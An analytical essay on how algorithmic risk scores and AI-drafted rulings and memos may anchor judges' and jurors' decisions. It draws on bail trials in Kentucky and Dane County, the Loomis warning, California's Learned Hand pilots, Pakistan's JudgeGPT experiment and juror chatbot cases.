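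*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) examines whether following an algorithm protects a judge from blame. Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone, in another the judge agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation, and in a third the judge disagreed with an algorithm that recommended prison.

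In the first experiment, with 2,765 participants, people blamed the judge about 9 per cent more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 per cent more for disagreeing with it. In a second experiment with 1,423 participants, neither difference was statistically significant. Neither experiment found that agreeing with the algorithm reduced blame. Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who went along with the algorithm had failed to do her own job.

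Judges may still believe that the recommendation protects them from blame, and that belief would be enough to change their decisions. They may also worry less about what the average citizen thinks than about criticism from a newspaper or an election opponent. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after someone given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. In Kentucky, the recommendation also had the authority of a state law, which probably protects judges better than a vendor's software does. Avoiding blame remains a plausible explanation for the Kentucky result, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

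### The Dane County trial

Kentucky changed its law for everyone at once, whereas researchers in Dane County ran a randomized trial. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it was the first such trial of risk scores in criminal courts. The judge received the PSA printout only if the case number was even. The early data cover 1,891 cases.

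The judge could require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a promise to return to court with no payment required. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect. The judge accepted 705 signature bonds in each group.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the judge's decisions separately for each PSA recommendation. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. The printout therefore made the judge harsher towards some defendants and more lenient towards others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall totals.

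The full trial, which ran until the end of 2019, showed the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the court had the PSA and 58 per cent when it did not.

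Whether these changes made the decisions more accurate is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomization to get around this. A mistake is either a signature bond for someone who then offends or cash bail for someone who wouldn't have offended on a signature bond. The number of people who wouldn't have offended is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same share of both groups, so it drops out of the comparison:

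change in error rate = change in share given signature bonds who offended − change in share given signature bonds who did not

In Imai and colleagues' published data, the first share fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent with the printout, and the second rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. The error rate for new offences was thus just under 2 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any outcome they examined. They estimate that following the PSA in every case would have led to more cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge was probably right not to give it more weight.

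Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any benefit. The scores did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. Time spent in jail before trial didn't change significantly either, but some defendants with a high score had to find money they otherwise wouldn't have needed, with no measurable gain in safety. Those defendants can reasonably complain that the score carried too much weight, though they could contest the score because the lawyers on both sides also had access to the PSA.

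### Why high agreement proves little

Catalan officials' low reported rate of disagreement with RisCanvi, 3.2 per cent, is not necessarily a sign of automation bias, because officials might have made many of the same decisions without seeing its advice. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the printout was available and 69.9 per cent when it was not, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the advice.

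A better measure is the share of would-be disagreements that the advice removes:

(agreement with advice − agreement without it) / (1 − agreement without it)

This assumes that the advice never drives anyone away from it, so it is only a rough guide.

| Place | Agreement with advice | Agreement without it | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, low- and moderate-risk cases | about 46% | 31% | about 22% |
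| Dane County | 75.5% | 69.9% | about 19% |
| Catalonia | 96.8% | unknown | unknown |

By this measure, the 50% increase in lenient bail is similar to the "little overall impact" that Imai and colleagues report, though it sounds far bigger. The comparison isn't exact, because most Kentucky judges already had the risk level, and the recommendation there was always for leniency.

RisCanvi's effect on prison officials' ratings in Catalonia could be almost any size, because it depends on how often they would have matched the tool without seeing its score. If they would have matched it in 95 per cent of cases, the tool removed about a third of their disagreements with it. If they would have matched it in 70 per cent, it removed nearly nine-tenths. To find out, the prison service would have to let officials rate some prisoners without seeing the score. Even a large effect wouldn't establish automation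 bias, because the tool might have been right. The low rate of disagreement isn't reassuring either, since confirming a rating is presumably less work than changing it.

### What the 2026 review concludes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted such tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the null result from Dane County.

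*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines sentencing in Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores, but no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who rely on the study, think this decline should ease fears of automation bias.

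Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised depending on a defendant's age, marital status or employment, and harsher if the defendant was black. So a judge who overrides a score isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases. In another study in the review, a minority of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have paid attention to relevant details such as violent charges, while less successful judges were more inclined to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

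The review seems right that judges don't follow these tools blindly. But the evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion about over-reliance, since a judge can reject scores often and still follow them when they are wrong. The review also leaves out Albright's study, which would have made the effects look larger. It covers scores and short recommendations, so it provides little evidence of how judges respond to a full draft ruling.

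### How many cases carry a score

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with the Dane County result. It argues that a judge's responsiveness to risk scores may depend on how many of her cases come with one. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who sees the PSA in only half of her cases might largely ignore it so that she can decide every case by the same method. If she saw it every time, she might build it into her routine.

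In the simplest version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge follows the tool's advice only once the share of past cases with a score exceeds some threshold. If her threshold is 60 per cent, a trial that gives her scores in half of her cases would find no effect. A county that relied on this result might not expect her decisions to change when it introduced the tool for everyone. Raji and Liu also consider judges who stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, or after seeing the tool make mistakes. In each version, what happens in one case affects how the judge decides the next, but the usual analysis of a trial assumes that cases are independent.

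The same problem could also arise if a judge who reads hundreds of printouts learns which kinds of defendants the PSA rates as high risk and applies that knowledge to cases without a printout. The PSA would then influence decisions in both groups of cases, and the difference between them would understate its effect.

This argument is theoretical. Raji and Liu illustrate it with simulations based on the Dane County data, but don't show that the judge there behaved this way. The Kentucky result is compatible with the argument, since about 90 per cent of cases there qualified for the recommendation, but Kentucky differed in too many other ways to count as a test. Researchers could test it directly by giving some judges scores in a quarter of their cases and other judges scores in three-quarters.

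### The warning required by *State v. Loomis*

Courts have mostly tried to limit the influence of risk scores by warning judges about them. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret.

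The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.

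Such a warning gives the judge reasons to think the score less informative and so to give it less weight. There is less reason to expect it to prevent anchoring, since the lawyers who threw dice knew that the number was meaningless and it still affected their sentences. The requirement to give independent reasons may not help much either. If a high score makes incriminating facts easier to recall, the judge can sincerely cite those facts without realising that the score brought them to mind. A warning also doesn't remove the fear of being blamed for ignoring a high score.

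Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warning in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. The warning changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also became no better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording made little difference, and neither did telling them about the tool's low accuracy. The participants weren't judges and weren't passing sentence, so the result may not fully apply to *Loomis*.

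Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got participants to follow the advice less by combining striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But participants then disregarded the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

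## AI-drafted rulings and research memos in California and Pakistan

A draft ruling has more ways to influence a judge than a risk score does, because it supplies reasons that she would otherwise have to write herself. Suppose a worker sues for age discrimination and the employer asks the judge to end the case without a trial. Managers mention the worker's age in four places in the 2,000-page file. An AI draft recommends granting the employer's request. It quotes three of the four remarks, explains why each was harmless, and treats the managers' motives as the only issue.

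A conscientious judge will check this draft. She can confirm the three quotations, correct a date and soften a sentence, but that work won't lead her to the fourth remark. It also won't lead her to ask whether the company kept younger workers who had done the same thing, because that issue isn't in the draft. A score is a single value she can accept or reject, but when she reviews a draft, she also has to notice which issues and facts are missing.

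An AI draft also changes the judge's task from deciding who should win to checking the draft for errors. Some motions could reasonably go either way, so a draft without errors can still reach a result she wouldn't have reached alone. Accepting that result takes less effort than reversing it, which means rewriting most of the draft. If Englich is right that an anchor works by bringing supporting facts to mind, a draft does this directly by listing them.

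Drafts may be less dangerous than scores. A judge can test an argument in a way that she can't test a number, and a weak argument may put her off the conclusion. Judges have also long worked from memos and drafts by law clerks and research attorneys, who can overlook a fourth remark as easily as a machine can, so it is often fairer to compare an AI draft with a clerk's draft than with a blank page. But different clerks make different mistakes, whereas courts that buy the same tool may get the same omission in every similar case.

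### The Learned Hand pilots

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a tool made by the company Learned Hand. Mihalovich and Johnson report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to David Slayton, the court's executive officer.

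The user uploads the case file, and Learned Hand says they then receive preparation tailored to the type of motion, including an organised record, research, analysis and a draft. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the software can also use samples of a judge's writing. A judge might find it harder to read a draft critically if it is in her own style, because it would sound like something she had already thought through.

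A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may issue before a hearing, so that the lawyers can argue about it. If the judge forms her view by reading the AI's draft, the AI's judgment comes before hers, even though the process looks human-first. The tentative ruling then records the AI's conclusion with her edits, and the losing side has to talk her out of it at the hearing.

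Riverside County uses the same tool differently. Seven civil and probate attorneys have access to it under a $10,000 agreement, and they mostly use it to draft research memos that help judges reach decisions. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, says they don't use it for tentative rulings. The judge still sees the AI's analysis before forming a view, but an attorney reviews it first. The attorney may catch the AI's mistakes, but she may also anchor on its analysis, and the judge may then trust the memo more because a colleague has reviewed it.

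In Los Angeles, whether the decision comes before the AI draft seems to depend on the judge. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, told Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that she asks it for the controlling authorities on a subject. She also uses AI to help draft rulings, but says she decides first. Neither court appears to require its judges to do so.

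Both courts have considered using AI in more serious cases. The Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the plan covers motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief from people already convicted. Mihalovich and Johnson also obtained emails in which Riverside officials suggested starting with criminal matters with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. Slayton says the Los Angeles court won't go beyond civil cases until its leaders are comfortable.

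The tool's most controversial potential use involves California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. At a luncheon in March, two senior Los Angeles judges reportedly said that the tool could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny these petitions or let them proceed. A judge who was there feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis", which is anchoring. Slayton and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, deny any plan to use the tool this way, though a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it.

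An AI draft could do particular harm here because prisoners send these petitions directly to the court and get an appointed lawyer only after the court has found merit in the case. If the judge anchors on a draft that recommends denial, nobody on the prisoner's side can point out what it missed.

### Disclosure and accuracy

Both courts' policies require a judge or employee to disclose using generative AI only if it wrote the entire document. A judge who edits a few sentences of an AI draft can therefore presumably issue it without telling anyone. The rule does not cover the case that matters most for anchoring, in which the AI supplies the conclusion and structure and a human revises the wording.

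Both courts refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether the parties know when someone is testing the tool on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said testing uses motions judges have already decided, and that the court is "several months, if not years, away" from implementing such a tool. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and Slayton's description of judges preparing tentative rulings sounds like work on live cases, though they could be practising on old files. The pilot, due to last a year, was still under way in June 2026, when the court's top civil judge, Lawrence Riff, discussed it on the podcast that accompanies Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026).

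California's chief justice set up a task force on generative AI in May 2024, according to California Courts' *Chief Justice Creates Task Force on Use of Generative AI* (2024). The state's Judicial Council later required courts to adopt a policy before using the technology, and most superior courts now have one. Of the 51 that had answered CalMatters' requests for records, about a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

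A party can respond to the reasons in a tentative ruling, unlike a defendant faced with a printout that only the judge has seen. But if the worker's lawyer in the discrimination case knew that an AI had searched the 2,000 pages, she would have a reason to look for remarks it had missed. She would have even less chance to respond to research memos, since courts don't normally show them to the parties.

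Learned Hand says it tests its tool for accuracy and bias, but it hasn't published any results. The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but hasn't said how it will measure these. The closest public figures come from a 2024 Stanford University study, cited by Wu, which found mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from legal AI tools made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The study did not measure Learned Hand's accuracy, and both companies say their products have improved a lot since then.

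The company's main safeguards are several rounds of automatic verification and links from the output to the case file. The links should help a judge discover an invented quotation, but they can't help her discover the fourth remark, because the draft doesn't link to what it omits. A useful accuracy test would have to count omissions as well as false statements, for example by running the tool on files in which experienced lawyers had already marked every relevant passage.

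### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes works in the opposite order. He told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he decides the case first and then has an AI tool draft the ruling, so the draft can't anchor his choice of winner.

Although Rodriguez reaches his decision before AI drafts the ruling, he also uses AI to prepare for the hearing. He usually begins by having a tool produce a timeline and a list of each side's claims, and he may ask it to identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he said, he would upload the whole file and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool missed a remark, he could reach his decision without knowing about it, and an AI-written ruling would then omit it too. He describes the tool as "an extra set of eyes" and says he does his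 own preparation, which would protect him as long as he also reads the evidence the tool doesn't select.

A judge who tries to justify a decision in writing sometimes finds that she can't, and changes her mind. If she decides first and then has AI write the reasons, she may lose this check on her first impression, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for whichever result she names. She could keep some of the check by writing down her main reasons, as well as the result, before she asks for a draft.

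Two rulings from 2025 show that review can miss serious errors. Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey, issued rulings that cited nonexistent cases, misdescribed a plaintiff's allegations and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. The judges corrected the rulings after lawyers in the cases alerted them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that both judges admitted in letters in October 2025, after questions from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff had used AI. Neals has since banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers.

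These errors came to light because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. If the drafts had cited real cases but ignored the strongest argument for one side, the lawyers might well have attributed the omission to the judge's own view. We can therefore learn more from the known incidents about invented citations than about anchoring. The incidents do show that a judge can sign a ruling without checking its text closely.

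### What federal judges say they do

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of federal bankruptcy, district and appeals court judges. In December 2025 the team emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily.

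Few judges reported using AI to help make decisions or draft case documents. Of the 110 who answered a question about what they used AI for, 33 used it for legal research and 17 to review documents. Five said they used it to inform decisions, two to make decisions, and two to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. These counts are too small to give a precise estimate for all judges. Even if the respondents were typical, two of the 110 respondents could correspond to anywhere from about four to 110 judges in the whole population.

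The judges who responded may not have been typical. Those with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply, and some judges may not have wanted to admit to using it. Only six appeals judges responded. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work, yet had earlier reported using one of the tools, three of them every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have overlooked something or used the tools too seldom to count it.

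"Legal research" may also include more AI determinations than the name suggests. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that his court's tool can analyse the parties' pleadings and report whether the law supports them. A judge could reasonably call this research, but the answer may amount to a view on who should win. The survey results don't show whether judges read such answers before or after forming their own opinion.

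Judges also don't always know whether their staff use AI. About 40 per cent said that other people in their chambers used it for legal research, some didn't know, and 24.1 per cent had no official policy on it. A judge without a policy could easily receive a memo that started as an AI draft and take it for her clerk's independent work. One respondent described a clerk who took a safer approach, finishing her own memo before asking an AI, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake, but they couldn't mislead her because her own memo was already done.

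### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest experiment so far took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and has the model answer with citations the judge can open.

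The experiment included 1,559 judges, about half of all the trial judges in the country. All had volunteered for a course. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

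Targeted training increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, at least four times as many as judges who had access but took only the general course.

The course also changed what judges used JudgeGPT for. Compared with the general-training group, they used a larger share of their requests to improve or summarise text and a smaller share to ask open legal questions. The course had warned them that the model was especially likely to invent answers to open questions. Mehmood and colleagues also found signs that these judges more often made the decision themselves and then asked the AI to carry it out, much as Rodriguez does with his drafts.

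This is encouraging, but these are shares of a much larger number of prompts. If a judge sends four times as many prompts, the share asking the AI to decide has to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of such prompts the same. Across all users, about a fifth of prompts asked the AI to do something substantive, such as assess the right decision or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

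### More cases and slightly fewer appeals

Court records don't show how many cases each judge resolved, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. They took the first group to receive JudgeGPT and targeted training, in March 2024, and calculated its share of the judges in each district. They then examined whether districts with higher shares resolved more cases in 2024 than in earlier years. Their estimate works out as

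extra cases a year = 9,239 × share of judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training

At the median share of 20 per cent, this gives about 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200. Surveyed judges didn't report working longer hours, so the gain doesn't seem to come from extra effort.

This result is less secure than the one about usage. The tool was assigned randomly among volunteers, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random, and a district with many keen volunteers may have been improving anyway. The comparison also can't separate the tool's effect from that of the training, because the judges who took only the general course didn't start until 2025. In addition, the paper's summary table lists a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a mistake in the table, but if values that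 large entered the calculation, a few districts could be responsible for much of the estimate. The estimate did stay positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

Appeals fell slightly, by less than 1 per cent from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so it is safer to say that appeals didn't noticeably rise. It will take years to find out how many of the appeals succeed.

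The researchers also had GPT compare earlier and later rulings that judges had submitted through the courses. It preferred the later ruling in about 59 per cent of comparisons for the targeted-training group and 42 per cent for the control group, though the difference is statistically weak. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with GPT's choices about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The rulings may therefore have become somewhat better written and argued, but a well-argued ruling can still favour the wrong side, and an AI that improves the writing could make the error harder to notice.

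### Did the AI change who won?

None of these measures shows whether JudgeGPT's view changed who won. In their conclusion, Mehmood and colleagues report finding no increase in gender or pro-Muslim bias in case outcomes, but the test they describe scored the language of the rulings, after adjusting for which way the judge had decided. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every form of biased decision.

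Appeal rates can't settle whether the AI's answers change who wins, either. Suppose that in 1,000 disputes the answers lead judges to rule for 25 plaintiffs who would otherwise have lost and against 25 who would otherwise have won. The winner changes in 50 cases, but the number of losers and the plaintiffs' overall success rate stay the same, and the losers may appeal just as often.

A change in winners could also be too rare to show up in district totals, even though it would matter to the people who lost. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, or about 1,060 in 40 weeks. If judges used a fifth of 200 prompts to hand the AI something substantive, those 40 requests would amount to at most about four for every 100 cases. If the AI's answer changed the winner in a quarter of those, it would affect about 1 per cent of cases.

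To detect it, an experimenter would need to know what the AI concluded in each case, including cases in which the judge never saw its answer. She could have the tool produce a draft for every motion and choose at random whether the judge sees it before deciding. As in the Dane County trial, the difference between the two groups in how often judges agreed with the AI would measure the effect of the advice.

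If judges agree with the AI in 85 per cent of cases when they see its draft and in 75 per cent when they don't, the draft changes the winner in about one case in ten, assuming it never drives a judge away from its conclusion. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 250 motions in each group, or roughly 80 in total for each of the six judges in the Los Angeles pilot. That seems feasible in a court that receives about 1.2 million cases a year.

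A third group of motions could test whether it matters when the judge sees the AI's draft. She would record a provisional judgment and her main reasons before reading the draft, then issue a final ruling. In a fourth group, she could receive a memo from a research attorney who hadn't used AI, since many judges already start from an attorney's memo. If that memo influenced judges as much as the AI's draft did, the accuracy of each document would matter more than whether AI wrote it.

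As with risk scores, a judge's agreement with a draft doesn't by itself show whether the draft helped or harmed. Independent judges could decide a sample of the same motions without seeing the AI's conclusion or the original ruling, but their decisions would be an imperfect standard because experienced judges disagree about difficult motions. A more direct test of anchoring would randomly give each judge one of two competent draft rulings on the same motion, one for each side. If the winner depended on which draft the judges received, the drafts would have influenced them beyond the evidence in the file.

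Nobody could ethically do this to people with live cases. The Los Angeles court could do it with the old motions it says it uses for testing, if the judges hadn't seen them before. But judges may decide old files differently from live cases, as Ebbesen and Konečni's bail study suggests.

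## Jurors who learn what an AI concluded

When a judge adopts an AI draft, the losing side can read the ruling and appeal against its reasoning. Jurors deliberate in secret and usually return a verdict of a word or two, without giving reasons. They may use only the evidence the judge has admitted and the law she has explained to them. If a juror asks a chatbot who should win, neither side can reply to its answer, and nobody can tell from the verdict whether the answer influenced the jury.

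Jurors can also use AI chatbots without a court providing them. Half of Americans had used one by 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026).

### How courts find out

In June 2026, a court in Georgia was choosing a jury for the trial of Lacy Boles, whom prosecutors accuse of shooting her husband. She says he took his own life. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that a prospective juror asked ChatGPT about the case and told others in the waiting group its answer. The court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci, who held the prospective juror in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled the trial for November.

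Court TV doesn't give the wording of the question or the answer, so ChatGPT may not have expressed any view on Boles's guilt. Even a neutral summary of old news reports could have harmed her, because it might have included claims the jury would never hear in court.

On the same day, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had done research online and shared it with other jurors. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) doesn't mention a chatbot. Courts have dealt with jurors' web searches for years, and those cases suggest how judges are likely to discover chatbot use.

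Courts usually learn of a juror's own research because the juror talks about it or someone happens to find it. In Cardiff, an usher overheard Paul Richards telling other jurors about joint enterprise murder, which he had read about in an online newspaper article. He went to prison for four months, according to the Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025). In the Australian trial of Bruce Lehrmann, a juror's research was found during routine tidying. The judge had told the jury at least 17 times not to look for outside information, according to The Conversation's *Lehrmann trial aborted after juror accessed own information*.

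If a juror consults a chatbot in private and tells nobody, the court may never find out, so the known cases can't show how common this is. In June 2026, National Law Review said it knew of no report of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI, but that such use had probably gone undetected.

A chatbot can apply the law to the facts a juror types in and tell her who should win, whereas a web search usually returns pages that she has to apply to the case herself. National Law Review argues that jurors know to distrust an informal web page but may take a chatbot's polished answer for reliable law, even if it describes the wrong state's rules. That's plausible, though the article cites no experiment comparing the two.

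Jurors have reasons to ask an AI even when they aren't trying to investigate the defendant. In *Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case* (2026), a juror in a Los Angeles County murder trial told The Signal that the jury had argued over the meaning of "consciously" and "deliberately", while some members had withdrawn from the discussion and were looking at their phones. Social media use, not AI, ended that trial, but a juror who wants to settle an argument over a legal term might well see a chatbot as a dictionary.

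### What a judge can ask afterwards

If a judge learns of the research before the verdict, she can question the jurors, replace one of them, tell the others to disregard what they heard, or start again with a new jury. After the verdict she has fewer options, because whoever challenges it has to show that it is unsafe without reopening the jury's deliberations.

US courts start from *Remmer v. United States*, a 1954 Supreme Court decision. Someone had suggested to a juror in a tax evasion trial that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The court held that private contact with a juror about a pending case is "presumptively prejudicial", so the government had to show that it was harmless. Appeal courts have since disagreed about how strong this presumption is.

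A verdict can stand after an intrusion, despite the presumption. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes a case in which jurors asked for help with video equipment and a technician entered the jury room during deliberations. The appeals court refused to set aside the defendant's sentence. A chatbot's opinion on guilt would be much harder to dismiss as harmless, because it addresses the question the jury has to decide. But *Remmer* concerned a person who approached a juror, so a court might instead treat a chatbot's answer like a newspaper article the juror had looked up.

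Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) generally bars a juror from testifying about what the jury said in its deliberations or what affected anyone's vote. The rule has exceptions for prejudicial outside information and improper outside influence. A juror could therefore testify that another juror read out ChatGPT's answer, but not that the answer persuaded her to convict.

The judge then has to estimate how the answer would have affected a typical juror. Asking the real jurors might not settle the question, because they may be unable to explain their own votes, just as most of the lawyers who threw dice before passing sentence didn't realise that the number had influenced them.

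To make this estimate, the judge needs to know what the jurors read. In a Mississippi case, jurors had searched the internet for legal terms and sentences, and the trial judge refused a new trial without holding a hearing. The Court of Appeals of Mississippi (2025) says it sent the case back in 2023 with instructions to identify the specific materials and decide whether they could reasonably have affected the verdict.

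Chatbots complicate this task. Harvey (2025), a retired New Zealand judge, points out in *Why AI might pose a risk to a fair trial* that a chatbot's answer may vary with the wording of the question and has no fixed web address. Harvey is mainly concerned that courts can't order anyone to take down such an answer before a trial, as they can with a prejudicial article. Because answers vary, a judge who later types in the juror's question may also get a different answer from the one the juror saw.

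A saved conversation with an AI can be better evidence than a browsing history because it contains the exact question and answer, but only if the juror keeps it. In one New York case, according to the New York Appellate Digest, a forensic examination showed that a juror had deleted scores of messages, in whole or in part, and her entire browsing history.

Courts don't always order a new trial, even when the facts are clear. In another New York case, a juror told the others what he or she had read about false confessions. The judge instructed them to disregard it and later asked each of them whether the verdict rested only on the evidence. All said yes, and the appeal court found no prejudice, the New York Appellate Digest reports. In Georgia, a judge refused a defendant a new trial although two jurors testified that members of their jury had considered outside research, according to The Georgia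 Virtue's *Admissions of Juror Misconduct Not Enough for New Trial*.

A harder case would be a juror who gives a chatbot only the admitted evidence and asks what follows from it. The juror learns no new facts about the case but gets an analysis that the parties can't answer. A California judge may have faced a similar problem without any AI. *Judge declares mistrial after juror used spreadsheet in Edison fire case*, a brief notice from EIN Presswire, reports that the judge found a juror's use of a laptop spreadsheet had improperly introduced outside analysis. A chatbot's conclusion could presumably lead to a mistrial too.

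### The English offence

Under section 20A of the Juries Act 1974, a juror in England and Wales commits an offence by intentionally seeking information during the trial when she knows, or ought to know, that it may be relevant to the case. Seeking information includes asking a question and searching an electronic database, and the section covers information about the law as well as about the people involved. Asking a chatbot what "intent" means would almost certainly qualify.

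Section 20B makes it a separate offence to pass the results to another juror. Each offence carries up to two years in prison, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes that a conviction disqualifies the person from jury service for ten years.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the information changed anyone's vote, so they avoid the difficulty that Rule 606(b) creates. But punishing the juror doesn't decide whether the defendant should have a new trial. The threat of prison may also make jurors less willing to admit what they did, although other jurors can still report them. In one case, eight jurors confirmed that a former police officer had told them about his research into the defendant, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant*.

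### From one juror to twelve

In January 2021, a jury at Huntingdon Crown Court went home split five to seven over a punch that had broken someone's cheekbone. That night the foreman, Timothy Chapman, asked a search engine, "How hard is it to break bones?" The Law Gazette reports that his research changed other jurors' minds, and the jury convicted. Chapman later received a suspended prison sentence.

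A chatbot's answer could spread in the same way. The juror might read it aloud or present its argument as her own. In the second case, the other jurors wouldn't know there was a source to question. They could still find a flaw in the argument during deliberation, but if the chatbot had supplied a false fact or misstated the law, they might have no way to check it.

In their 1966 study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first vote won about nine times in ten. A simple calculation shows why it matters how many jurors have seen the AI's answer before that vote. Suppose that each of 12 jurors in a close case has an even chance of favouring conviction, and that their first votes are otherwise unrelated. Suppose also that reading a chatbot's answer in favour of conviction raises a juror's chance to 60 per cent.

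| Who reads the answer before the first vote | Chance that at least 7 of 12 favour conviction |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% |
| One juror | 41% |
| All twelve | 67% |

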